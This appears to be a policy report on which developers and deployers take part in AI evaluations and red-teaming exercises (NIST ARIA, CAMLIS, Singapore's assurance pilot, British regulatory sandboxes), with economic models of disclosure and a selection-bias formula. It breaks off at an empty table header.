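Greenberg and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking with the proprietary model in first place, since each application did a different task and the method did not yet measure uncertainty. The order also depends on which tests NIST counts. The meal planner's high overall score comes entirely from the scripted test, and the script in the pilot report consists of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The meal planner scored lower than the television guide with both groups of human testers. If NIST had left out the scripts, the television guide would have had the worst result.

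NIST's experts annotated 508 dialogues, according to the appendices to the pilot report (NIST, 2025). In the judgements that NIST calls calibrated, the experts found that an application had broken a scenario's rules in 49 of 267 cases, or 18 per cent. Like the DEF CON figures, this rate may not hold for ordinary users.

The plan scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but the report on the pilot did not come out until November of that year. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Another public body could use it to run its own version. A housing ministry, for example, could keep the three kinds of test and replace the television guide with a tenants' chatbot, and companies like Tenbury could then enter the product they actually sell.

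### The exercise at CAMLIS

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a government partner held a red-teaming exercise at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, for developers whose applications they had accepted. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the partner or the developers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme and identifies four targets: Meta's language model Llama, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

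Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets as office productivity software, with features such as turning text into video and answering questions about a set of documents. That description fits Synthesia well but Llama rather badly, since Llama is a general model on which other companies build products. Three of the four developers seem to have entered products, while Llama's developer entered a model.

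The organisers drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest and divided them into two teams. The Decoder reports about 40 people, which may include others who helped. The testers tried to cause harmful behaviour in six categories from NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. They also judged whether the guide was useful for planning such tests. Representatives of the companies were present.

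Over two days the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some testers thought parts of the NIST guide were too vague to apply. The organisers finished a report, but it was never published, so outsiders can't tell how many of the findings came from each of the four systems, or whether most came from one. The total is also a poor measure of how secure the systems were by normal standards, because the organisers had picked testers who were unusually good at breaking systems.

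### Size, product and country

The table sets out who took part in each exercise. The country column refers to the developers' home countries.

| Exercise | How developers got in | Developers | What they submitted | Countries | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Apparently by invitation | Eight, from Google and Meta to Cohere and Stability AI | Language models, some with added safeguards | United States, Canada, Britain | 2,244, including 220 sponsored students |
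| DEF CON 2024 | As the organisers' partner | Allen Institute for AI | One open language model with a filter | United States | 495 |
| ARIA pilot, 2024 | Open call | Five organisations | Seven chat applications for set scenarios | Not in the published abstract | 457 enrolled for red teaming, plus field testers |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Application, judged against criteria | Meta, Anote, Synthesia, Robust Intelligence | Three products and one language model | United States, Britain | Drawn from the 30 top scorers in the ARIA contest |

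The developers at the 2023 challenge and the CAMLIS exercise differed more clearly in their kind of business than in their size. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, took part in both, and the 2023 challenge already included Cohere, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which were all tiny compared with Google at the time. Every developer at the 2023 challenge was there as a supplier of language models, whereas most of those at CAMLIS sold something for a particular job. The CAMLIS developers were still not typical of smaller developers. Robust Intelligence's business was protecting AI systems, so it presumably knew far more about testing than a company like Tenbury.

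The move to products also changed the tests. In 2023 the organisers could set all eight models the same 21 tasks, because any of them could attempt a sum or a question about voting. A video generator and a document search tool have much less in common, so at CAMLIS the organisers wrote a separate scenario for each system. Such results are more useful to a prospective buyer but much less useful for comparing developers.

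Each system also received less testing in the later exercises. In 2023, testers held an average of nearly 2,200 conversations per model. The ARIA pilot had about 73 annotated dialogues per application, and at CAMLIS a few dozen people shared four systems over two days. These figures count different things, and expert testers may well find more faults in an hour than beginners do. But a few dozen conversations can miss a fault that two thousand would probably reveal, so a developer whose system had few findings in the later exercises had passed a less thorough test in that respect.

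All four exercises took place in the United States or online for American testers, and almost all the developers named in the sources were American. The exceptions were Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI and Synthesia, which are British. None of the lists includes a Chinese developer. ARIA accepted entries from anywhere, but foreign companies had to work in English and sign an agreement with a US agency.

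In these four cases, open calls brought in application makers and invitations brought in model makers, but the cases can't establish that the recruitment method caused the difference, because almost everything else varied too. The 2023 challenge had the president's backing and thousands of spectators, while the ARIA pilot asked companies to build a television guide. The exercises were also not independent, since Humane Intelligence helped to run three of them and the CAMLIS testers came from the ARIA contest. The type of product at each event largely followed from what the organisers asked for, and would probably have been much the same if they had invited application makers directly.

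With so few entrants, one company's decision can change the overall pattern. If Meta had not applied to CAMLIS, the exercise would have had no large developer and no general language model, and it would look like a complete change from 2023. The cases do show that some companies will submit finished products to outside attack when an organiser offers the chance, as three did at CAMLIS.

They don't show how common that willingness is. Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many developers applied to CAMLIS or how many the organisers turned down. The same figures are missing for the ARIA pilot. If 500 companies had a suitable chatbot and knew about the call, the pilot's five entrants would mean that 99 per cent stayed away, and NIST would need to make taking part easier or more rewarding. If only ten such companies knew about it, half of them entered, and NIST would need to publicise the call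 more widely. An organiser could tell which was the case by recording how many developers it contacted, how many applied and how many it rejected.

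## Which hospitals, banks and other users of AI take part

Hospitals, banks and other users of AI take part in evaluations mainly through programmes for products that people already use or soon will. Singapore runs one open to any industry, and British regulators run one for finance and one for medical devices. The US Defense Department has tested chatbots for its own medical services, and every EU country must have a supervised trial scheme by August 2027. Some of these programmes also admit the companies that make the products, and these companies are nearly all of the participants in the British medical programme.

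### Testing a service

A developer enters only a model, while a deployer enters a whole service, including its data, its staff and the people it serves. Suppose a housing association puts Tenbury's chatbot on its website and asks two employees to check every answer about eviction. After three months without finding a mistake, the employees might stop reading closely. That fault isn't in the model, and Tenbury couldn't find it by testing the chatbot in its own office.

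The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, notes that tolerance for error depends on the setting, so a hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk can. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the testing firm Resaro found that results also depend on the system around the model, and that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the subject and how the prompt was structured. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence about a service that uses it, and one hospital's good result may not hold at a hospital with different records.

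Testers also need the deployer's help to decide what counts as a failure. An automatic score for a medical summary may weight every statement equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, entered an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should have the next examination, following American guidelines. The application uses a version of Claude with further training. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a software consultancy, tested it.

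The hospital had been scoring its summaries with a ready-made accuracy measure but doubted that the score was reliable. SoftServe used two more specific checks on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had supplied the right answers. One check compared the eight facts with the experts' facts, and the other compared the recommendation with the experts'. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into computer code to work out which recommendation followed from a given set of facts.

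Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Under the American guidelines, for example, an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) of at least 10 millimetres normally calls for another colonoscopy in three years. So does an adenoma with villous tissue, a growth pattern that carries a higher risk. If the application misses villous tissue in a 12-millimetre adenoma, it will still recommend three years because of the size. If it misses villous tissue in a single 6-millimetre adenoma, it will recommend seven to ten years, and the patient will wait at least four years too long.

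A test of the model alone would probably have missed this, because it could have measured how well Claude reads medical text in general but not how the hospital's prompt and the guidelines' rules combined to hide an error. SoftServe found that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, as the hospital's prompt did, so the application's design was apparently at least partly at fault. A test of the whole application would also have missed the error if the testers had looked only at the final recommendation.

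The hospital and SoftServe spent about 30 hours on the test. They kept the error rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the facts were wrong. The foundation acknowledges that 100 reports could not cover the variety in the hospital's documents.

### Thirty applications in Singapore

The hospital was one of 17 organisations in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation ran from February to May 2025. The pilot matched them with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or on its way to launch, and had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound. An outside firm had to test the application, not just its model. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

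The foundation calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them (Fourtitude, MIND Interview, Tookitaki, ultra mAInds and Unique) entered products meant for their business clients, which makes them more like Tenbury than the housing association. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and the other five served customers or the public.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme with an extra entry condition. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, each entry must make "a net new contribution" to what the organisers know, for instance by coming from an industry the pilot didn't cover. This makes sense for a body that wants to write testing standards, but it means the organisers select for variety. After testing one tenants' chatbot, they might turn down a second, even if many housing associations wanted to join. The range of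 sectors therefore partly reflects the organisers' choices and is a poor measure of which sectors are keenest on testing.

AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, including the pilot's 17. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS twice each, so the 30 applications come from 27 organisations. The table groups the applications by approximate field.

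| Field | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 7 | Standard Chartered, UOB, Kasikorn Business Technology Group, Tookitaki, Unique, an unnamed wealth manager, an unnamed insurer |
| Office work and software | 6 | City Developments, Earlybird AI, Home Team Science & Technology Agency, NCS, ultra mAInds, an unnamed manufacturer |
| Health and medical training | 5 | Changi General Hospital (two), MSD, Nanyang Technological University's medical school, Synapxe |
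| Recruitment and careers | 4 | impress.ai, Jobstreet, MIND Interview, NCS |
| Customer service | 4 | Changi Airport Group, Fourtitude (two), an unnamed retailer |
| Scams and misinformation | 2 | CheckMate, ST Engineering |
| Law | 1 | Singapore Academy of Law |
| Emotional support for children | 1 | MangaChat |

Thirteen of the pilot's 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two used tens of thousands or more. Finding no failures in a few hundred cases doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent. That may be good enough for a shop, but it offers little reassurance about Changi General Hospital's second entry, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about doses.

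Even specialists can underestimate how much testing they need. Catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. In the foundation's report on the pilot, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 are enough, but that many have only a 63 per cent chance of catching it.

A result can also go out of date as soon as the deployer changes the system in response to it. Nanyang Technological University's medical school entered a voice chatbot that plays a patient so that students can practise consultations. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the chatbot resisted manipulation better after repairs, but that fixing one fault sometimes caused another, and that its handling of English and Chinese became unstable after updates. Finding these new problems required testing the whole service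 a second time.

### Trials with a regulator

Participants in Singapore can keep regulators out, whereas in Britain regulators run the programmes themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms, offers AI Live Testing to firms that are "ready to use AI". The FCA names the first seven participants as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. FCA staff advise them, together with Advai, a testing firm that also worked on the Singapore pilot.

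The first group concentrated on retail services, such as help with debts and financial advice. The second group began testing in April 2026. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* describes a wider range of uses in this group, including payments by AI agents, identity checks and the detection of money laundering. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

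The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI. Government Transformation's *MHRA selects seven healthcare tools for next phase of ‘AI Airlock’ testing* lists the four pilot participants as Philips, Newton's Tree, OncoFlow and Automedica. For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency chose seven of 51 applications. It wanted a group that would show three regulatory problems from several angles, so a rejection is weak evidence about a product's quality.

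MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) lists the seven:

- TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes from what it hears in a consultation
- Numan's system for supporting people who want to lose weight
- NHS England's tool for summarising hospital records at discharge
- Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease
- DeepX Health's tool for assessing possible skin cancers
- Panakeia's PANProfiler and Octopath, which both look for signs of cancer in tissue images

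Of the seven participants, only NHS England belongs to the health service. Four (Numan, Eye2Gene, DeepX and Octopath) took part only in simulations, where experts discussed how regulation should apply to the product. The number of participants is therefore larger than the number of products tested in several environments.

TORTUS did go through such tests. Its makers tried two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in real clinical use. A filter that removed invented content worked in both. The second safeguard, meant to stop people from manipulating the system, sharply reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. Testing only with attackers would have exaggerated the second safeguard's value to an ordinary clinic.

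The MHRA also reports that about 39 per cent of real notes showed signs of out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and 20 per cent with them. It doesn't explain why the share fell even though the second safeguard had no effect. The filter for invented content may be the reason.

Staff behaviour can also change. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, and people at the agency's workshops warned that users may check a product less carefully once they trust it. A short trial would observe staff before they had built up that trust.

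The third phase of the Airlock opened in October 2026, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock* invites academics and makers of related tools, as well as device manufacturers, to apply. A separate call for mental health products followed on 23 November.

The European Union wants similar programmes, called regulatory sandboxes, in every member state. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. If it follows the plan in good faith, it avoids fines under the AI Act but remains liable for any harm. Developers of AI systems apply to take part, and a hospital that only uses an AI system can join as a developer's partner. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing.

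National authorities originally had until August 2026 to set up at least one sandbox each. An amendment that took effect in July moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies there will have four months to use it before those rules take effect.

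The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, again with priority for small firms. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that this sandbox is for systems under Article 75(1) of the Act. That article mainly concerns products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. Tenbury rents its model, so it would probably have to use a national sandbox. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of small technology firms, but only "assuming the sandbox delivers on accessibility". Priority doesn't help a firm that is ineligible or can't spare the staff to take part.

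### The US military's own test

In the American case, the Defense Department organised the evaluation itself, as a potential user of the models. Its AI office wanted to know how chatbots might fail in military medicine, and announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot in January 2025. According to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

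Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. It also helped to run the DEF CON challenge in 2023 and NIST's ARIA pilot. The department's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions an earlier exercise in spring 2024 that paid testers for what they found.

Clinicians were suitable testers because they can recognise a dangerous summary that a computer security student would accept. MeriTalk's *CDAO identifies more than 800 medical AI vulnerabilities* reports that the testers found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The department was testing prospective uses, so the results can't show how staff would handle the chatbots' mistakes in a working clinic.

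### Sectors and resources

Health and finance are the most common sectors. They account for 12 of Singapore's 30 applications and both British programmes, and the American pilot was also medical. Both sectors have strong regulators that can organise trials, and their organisations are used to documenting risks. The named participants include no social landlords, schools, social care providers, welfare offices or farms. Some such organisations may use chatbots that Fourtitude or another supplier entered, but the programmes did not test the chatbots in those settings.

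None of the Singaporean or British programmes sets a minimum size, and MangaChat took part alongside Standard Chartered, which suggests that small organisations can get in. The conditions still seem to favour applicants with money and staff. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* said that there would be no fee but that candidates were expected to pay for their own studies and access to data. In Singapore, the participant and the testing firm agree their own commercial terms, although the organisers were working towards partial funding. Many tests in the Singaporean pilot took 50 to 100 hours of the two teams' time, and a few took hundreds. On the AI Verify Foundation's website, a representative of PRISM Eval, one of the testing firms, complains of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" and asks for wider access for small firms.

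The evidence that these programmes attract organisations that were already careful is more mixed. An organisation that volunteers for outside tests probably takes the risks more seriously than most, and the FCA's requirement that firms be ready to use AI also supports this view. Changi General Hospital was measuring its summaries' accuracy before it joined. But Singapore's organisers do not ask to see the test results, so a company with a weak product risks less by entering. Only the MHRA reports how many applied, and the 44 it rejected might have been just as careful as the seven it chose.

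A housing association with one IT manager could meet all of Singapore's written conditions for Tenbury's chatbot. To repeat what the hospital did, it would also need 100 past questions from tenants, a housing lawyer to write the correct answers, and someone with the time to explain to the testers which mistakes could lead to a tenant losing their home.

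## Why organisations join or stay out

An organisation deciding whether to enter an evaluation weighs what it would gain against what it would have to spend or reveal. A housing association with one IT manager may stay out for lack of staff time, and a large AI firm may stay out to protect its trade secrets, even if both would do well in the tests. Staying out therefore doesn't reliably indicate a bad product, especially when the organisation is small. Economists have a simple argument that organisations with good products will always take part, so those that stay out must have bad ones, but it depends on conditions that AI testing often doesn't meet.

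### Benefits of entering

The most direct benefit of joining is testing that the entrant would otherwise have to arrange itself. Developers who enter NIST's ARIA programme sign the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, under which they pay no fee. The agreement lists as benefits assessment "in an impartial evaluation framework" and a part in designing evaluations. Tenbury would mainly want the assessment, while a larger firm that expects future standards to follow NIST's methods might care more about helping to design evaluations. In their June 2024 draft of the pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues also promised participants all the evaluation data, so Tenbury could have studied attacks on other companies' chatbots as well as its own.

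ARIA offers much less to a developer that wants publicity. Under the draft plan, NIST would name every participant in its report, but participants could not advertise their participation or make claims about their performance. The agreement also forbids them from implying that the government endorses their product. Tenbury entered the housing ministry's trial partly to help its sales, and ARIA would have done little for it there.

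Entrants also get to know officials and may hope to sell to them. That hope is most realistic when the organiser is a possible buyer, as the US Defense Department was when it tested chatbots for military medicine. An ARIA result would be less useful to a purchasing official, because the agreement states that the programme does not test products for operational use or certification. It is unclear how often taking part leads to a government contract.

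### Costs of entering

ARIA's technical requirements can force a developer to change its product. The application must start every session afresh, accept prompts of at least 512 characters and connect to NIST's interface, and no human may help write its answers. If Tenbury's chatbot remembered returning tenants, or passed hard questions about eviction to a housing adviser, the company would have to switch those features off, and an engineer would spend weeks preparing a version that no customer uses.

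The developer also pays for the computing, because the application stays on its own servers. The free testing supplements the developer's own. Schwartz and colleagues assume that entrants have already done conventional model testing, which they describe as extensive and expensive.

Taking part requires nearly as much work from a small company as from a large one. Tenbury's lawyer has to read the same six-page agreement as Google's. Tenbury has only 14 staff, so losing one engineer for a month might delay its next release.

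The agreement protects a developer's secrets fairly well. NIST gets no access to the developer's computer systems beyond the connection itself, and must delete the connecting software and passwords within 60 days of the project's end, though it may keep one copy for its records. But the application's answers do not count as proprietary, and NIST may publish them or share them with other entrants. A developer can leave at 30 days' notice, but NIST may go on using the answers it has already collected, even if they show the application doing badly.

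### Silence as a sign of weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the economists' argument in 1981. In it, sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free, but buyers can't judge quality themselves. The seller with the best product reveals its quality to stand out. Buyers then conclude that the remaining sellers' products are worse. This gives the second-best seller a reason to reveal its quality too, and so on down to the worst, in a process economists call unravelling.

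Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The others average 2.9, so an employer will assume that figure for anyone who doesn't reveal their grades. Every student above 2.9 then does better by revealing them. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades too. This continues until employers assume that anyone who doesn't reveal their grades has a 2.0.

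Evidence from other markets suggests that AI evaluations may not work like this. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average hospitals do not. Restaurants have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until the law made them. If AI evaluations did work like this, governments would not need to make them compulsory, and a buyer could treat every absent developer as a bad one.

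### A worked example with costs

Suppose the quality of large developers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one point for each point of quality they expect. Entering an evaluation costs a developer 15 points and proves its product's quality. Buyers assume that each unevaluated product has the average quality of all unevaluated products.

A developer with a quality of 40 keeps 25 points if it enters, while one with a quality of 20 keeps only 5. The dividing line is the quality, T, at which entering and staying silent give the same result. A developer at T keeps T − 15 by entering. If it stays silent, it gets T ÷ 2, the average quality of developers from 0 to T. The two amounts are equal when T is 30, so developers below 30 stay silent and buyers credit them with 15.

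For a group of small developers with the same range of quality, the same work might cost 40 points. Buyers know which developers are small and judge them separately. Entering and staying silent leave a small developer equally well off when T − 40 equals T ÷ 2, so T is 80. A small developer with a quality of 70 has a better product than most of the market, but it would have 30 points left if it entered and 40 if it stayed silent.

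| | Large developers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 15 | 40 |
| Quality above which they enter | 30 | 80 |
| Share that enters | 70% | 20% |
| Average quality of entrants | 65 | 90 |
| Average quality of silent developers | 15 | 40 |
| Average quality of the whole group | 50 | 50 |

A buyer who learns that a large developer stayed out should lower the estimate of its quality from 50 to 15, but for a small developer only to 40. Comparing only the developers that took part is also misleading, because the small ones look much better than the large ones although the two groups are equally good overall. According to Smith's notes, participation stops altogether when its cost reaches the gap between the best quality and the average. That gap is 50 points in this example, so another 10 points of cost would keep every small developer out.

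The example changes if buyers can't tell large developers from small ones. With equal numbers of each, the developers that stay out would have an average quality of about 30. Large developers would then stay out if their quality was below about 45, instead of 30, because buyers would allow for costs that large developers don't have.

Costs also complicate the case for more disclosure. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes that sellers disclose more than is good for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. In the example, large developers would earn an average of 50 points if none of them entered. When 70 per cent of them spend 15 points on entering, the average falls to 39.5, and no product has improved. Jovanovic advises care with the result, which seems to depend on special assumptions such as the impossibility of lying.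 The result also fits AI testing rather badly, because a developer can repair the faults that testers find, and the repairs may protect people who never bought the product, such as the tenants of a landlord who did.

### Unknown quality and anonymous results

The unravelling argument also fails, even without costs, when some developers don't know how good their products are. Smith's notes cover this case using a model that Dye published in 1985. Suppose that 25 developers in 100 have never tested their products properly and have nothing to reveal. The other 75 know their quality, which again ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The 25 developers below 33 can stay silent and pass for untested. Their average is about 17, and the untested developers average 50. Together the silent developers average 33, so a developer below that figure has no reason to reveal its quality.

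Tenbury could learn its quality by entering, but it would have to commit before seeing the result. If its quality was as likely to be 20 as 80, entering might benefit it on average and still be too risky, because one embarrassing transcript could lose the company its biggest customer. Dranove and Jin describe a related danger in compulsory disclosure, where a drug company that must publish everything it finds may run fewer studies of side effects.

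Anonymous results remove much of the reward for quality. If the organiser publishes scores without names, buyers can't pay more for the better product, and developers have only private reasons to enter, such as finding their own product's faults. If it publishes names without scores, buyers can only give every entrant equal credit. A weak developer then gains as much from entering as a strong one, and if their costs are the same, buyers can't infer anything about quality from a developer's absence. ARIA's published scores describe the applications but don't name their developers. However, the agreement lets a developer identify its own application's answers in a NIST publication, so a developer with impressive transcripts could partly undo the anonymity.

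Buyers also have to notice which suppliers are missing. A housing association that has never heard of the ministry's trial won't think less of a supplier for skipping it. Sometimes a whole industry has reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who are reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even if some brands are less harmful than others. A company that advertised the lowest error rate of any chatbot might likewise remind customers that chatbots make errors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives another reason for silence, uncertainty about what the audience wants. For example, a chatbot that refuses many questions could please a regulator but annoy a landlord.

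### Evidence from the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Whether a company files a report for the index is some guide to how it would respond to a government test, because filing is voluntary, takes work, and leads to a public score. It is only a rough guide, because the company is asked for information rather than access to a model.

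Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and seven filed reports. The share of companies that agreed to report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). All seven had also filed in 2024. The researchers then used public documents to score six companies that had not filed.

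01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons without saying who gave them. One company's team was too busy, and another company did not consider itself an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers (IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66) all sell to other businesses. Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation either, since Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia could easily have paid for the work, and Writer and AI21 Labs did it as start-ups.

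Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason for the largest firms. Anthropic replied to 27 of the 100 questions that the information was proprietary. Google said that exact figures for training compute could give "competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". IBM and Writer did publish their training compute, perhaps because their rivals had less to learn from it. A company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason as Google, so these statements alone don't show whether commercial secrecy was the real motive.

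Comparing one company's disclosures on different questions is more informative than comparing companies, because the company's size and staff stay the same. Twelve of the 13 scored companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of the models' risks at the time of release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits. The gap fits the idea that companies weigh the benefits of publishing against the drawbacks, but it could also arise if some companies had never tested for the risks and had nothing to publish.

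The index gives limited support to the view that not reporting is a sign of weakness. Companies that filed reports scored 54 on average, and those that did not scored 25. But part of the gap comes from the method, since a company's own report can include facts that outsiders could not have found. Wan and colleagues therefore looked at six questions that depend on public material, such as terms of use. Companies that filed averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that didn't file are therefore probably somewhat less open in general, although 13 companies are too few to be confident.

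A company can rate well without filing a report. Anthropic filed none in 2025 but scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, which all filed. It also came first in a think tank's safety ranking in July 2026, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Anthropic's staff did, however, discuss the scores at length with the researchers.

A company may also share information with officials that it does not make public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately. Microsoft declined to report to the index in 2025 but signed an agreement with CAISI the following May. xAI, which had also filed no report and tied for the lowest score, 14, signed one that month too.

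The index can't show which reason for declining matters most. The companies that declined have no scores, so nobody can check whether they were less open than those that submitted reports. The fall in participation has at least two possible causes. The researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, which would have made reports more work to prepare, and companies may have become less willing to answer in the same year.

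An organiser can get better evidence of why makers stayed out by testing some of their products. The housing ministry, for instance, could buy ordinary subscriptions to ten of the thirty-one chatbots whose makers declined, and ask them and the public versions of the nine entrants the same questions. If the two groups did equally well, it would be more likely that makers declined because of cost or lack of interest than because their products were bad.

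## How the choice of developers and versions changes the result

The nine chatbots in the housing ministry's trial may have a higher or lower failure rate than the forty that qualified. A short formula gives the size of this difference for any evaluation that covers only some of the developers it is meant to describe. A similar difference can arise within one company when it builds several versions of a model and enters only the one that scores best.

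### The formula for selection bias

Give each developer a 1 if it takes part and a 0 if it stays out, and record its result, such as its failure rate. Then:

average among participants − average among all = covariance of taking part with the result ÷ share taking part

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The calculation multiplies each developer's failure rate by 1 if it takes part or 0 if it doesn't, averages these products, and subtracts the share of developers taking part times the average failure rate of all developers. The covariance is negative if participants have a lower average failure rate than the rest, and zero if the two averages are equal.

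The formula holds because the product is zero for every developer that doesn't take part, so the average product is the participants' average multiplied by the share of developers taking part. Subtracting the second term and dividing by that share leaves the participants' average minus everyone's average.

Suppose that 5 of 20 developers enter a test and their models fail 2 per cent of the time, while the models of the other 15 fail 10 per cent of the time. The test result is 2 per cent, but the average for all 20 developers is (5 × 2 + 15 × 10) ÷ 20 = 8 per cent. The difference of −6 percentage points equals the covariance between participation and failure rate, divided by the share of developers taking part. Participation is 1 for developers that enter and 0 for the rest, so the average of participation times failure rate is 5 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The share taking part times the overall average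 failure rate is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The covariance is therefore 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.25 gives −6.

The gap also equals the share of developers that stayed out times the difference between the failure rates of entrants and absentees, here 0.75 × (2 − 10) = −6. A low turnout therefore doesn't bias the result if absentees fail at the same average rate as entrants. If half of 20 developers fail 2 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, the average is 6 per cent. A trial with two developers from each half reports exactly that average, while a trial with all ten of the better developers reports 2 per cent. An organiser who recruits more companies of the kind that already volunteer can therefore make the result less accurate.

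### Limits without assumptions

An organiser can't use the formula to correct a result without knowing how the absentees would have done, but it can still work out the best and worst cases. Suppose the 5 entrants take a pass-or-fail test and one fails. The failure rate among all 20 developers could be anywhere from 5 per cent (1 in 20), if all 15 absentees would pass, to 80 per cent (16 in 20), if all 15 would fail. The test results alone can't narrow that range.

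The range is 75 percentage points wide because 75 per cent of the developers are missing. If we assume that absentees fail at least as often as entrants, at least 3 of the 15 would fail, and the range narrows to 20 to 80 per cent. But that assumption is doubtful for small developers, who may stay out because of the cost.

Testing some of the products that did not take part is more reliable. If the organiser buys access to 5 of these 15 products and 2 fail, it knows of 3 failures, including 1 among the products that took part. The other 10 are still untested, so the failure rate for all 20 is between 15 and 65 per cent. If the organiser picked the 5 at random, it can also estimate that about 6 of the 15 would fail, which would make the overall rate 35 per cent, though a sample of 5 leaves that figure very uncertain.

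Published safety results for Chinese models are far sparser than this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. Even if all 31 had been given the same pass-or-fail test, the pass rate for all 857 could fall anywhere in a range 96 percentage points wide, because the results for the other 826 would be unknown. The companies may have tested many more models privately.

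### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Officials can fill part of this gap themselves, because many Chinese models are open-weight. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced ones and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. It has since tested at least four more Chinese models.

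| Chinese model | Results published | Capability | Safeguards, politics or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
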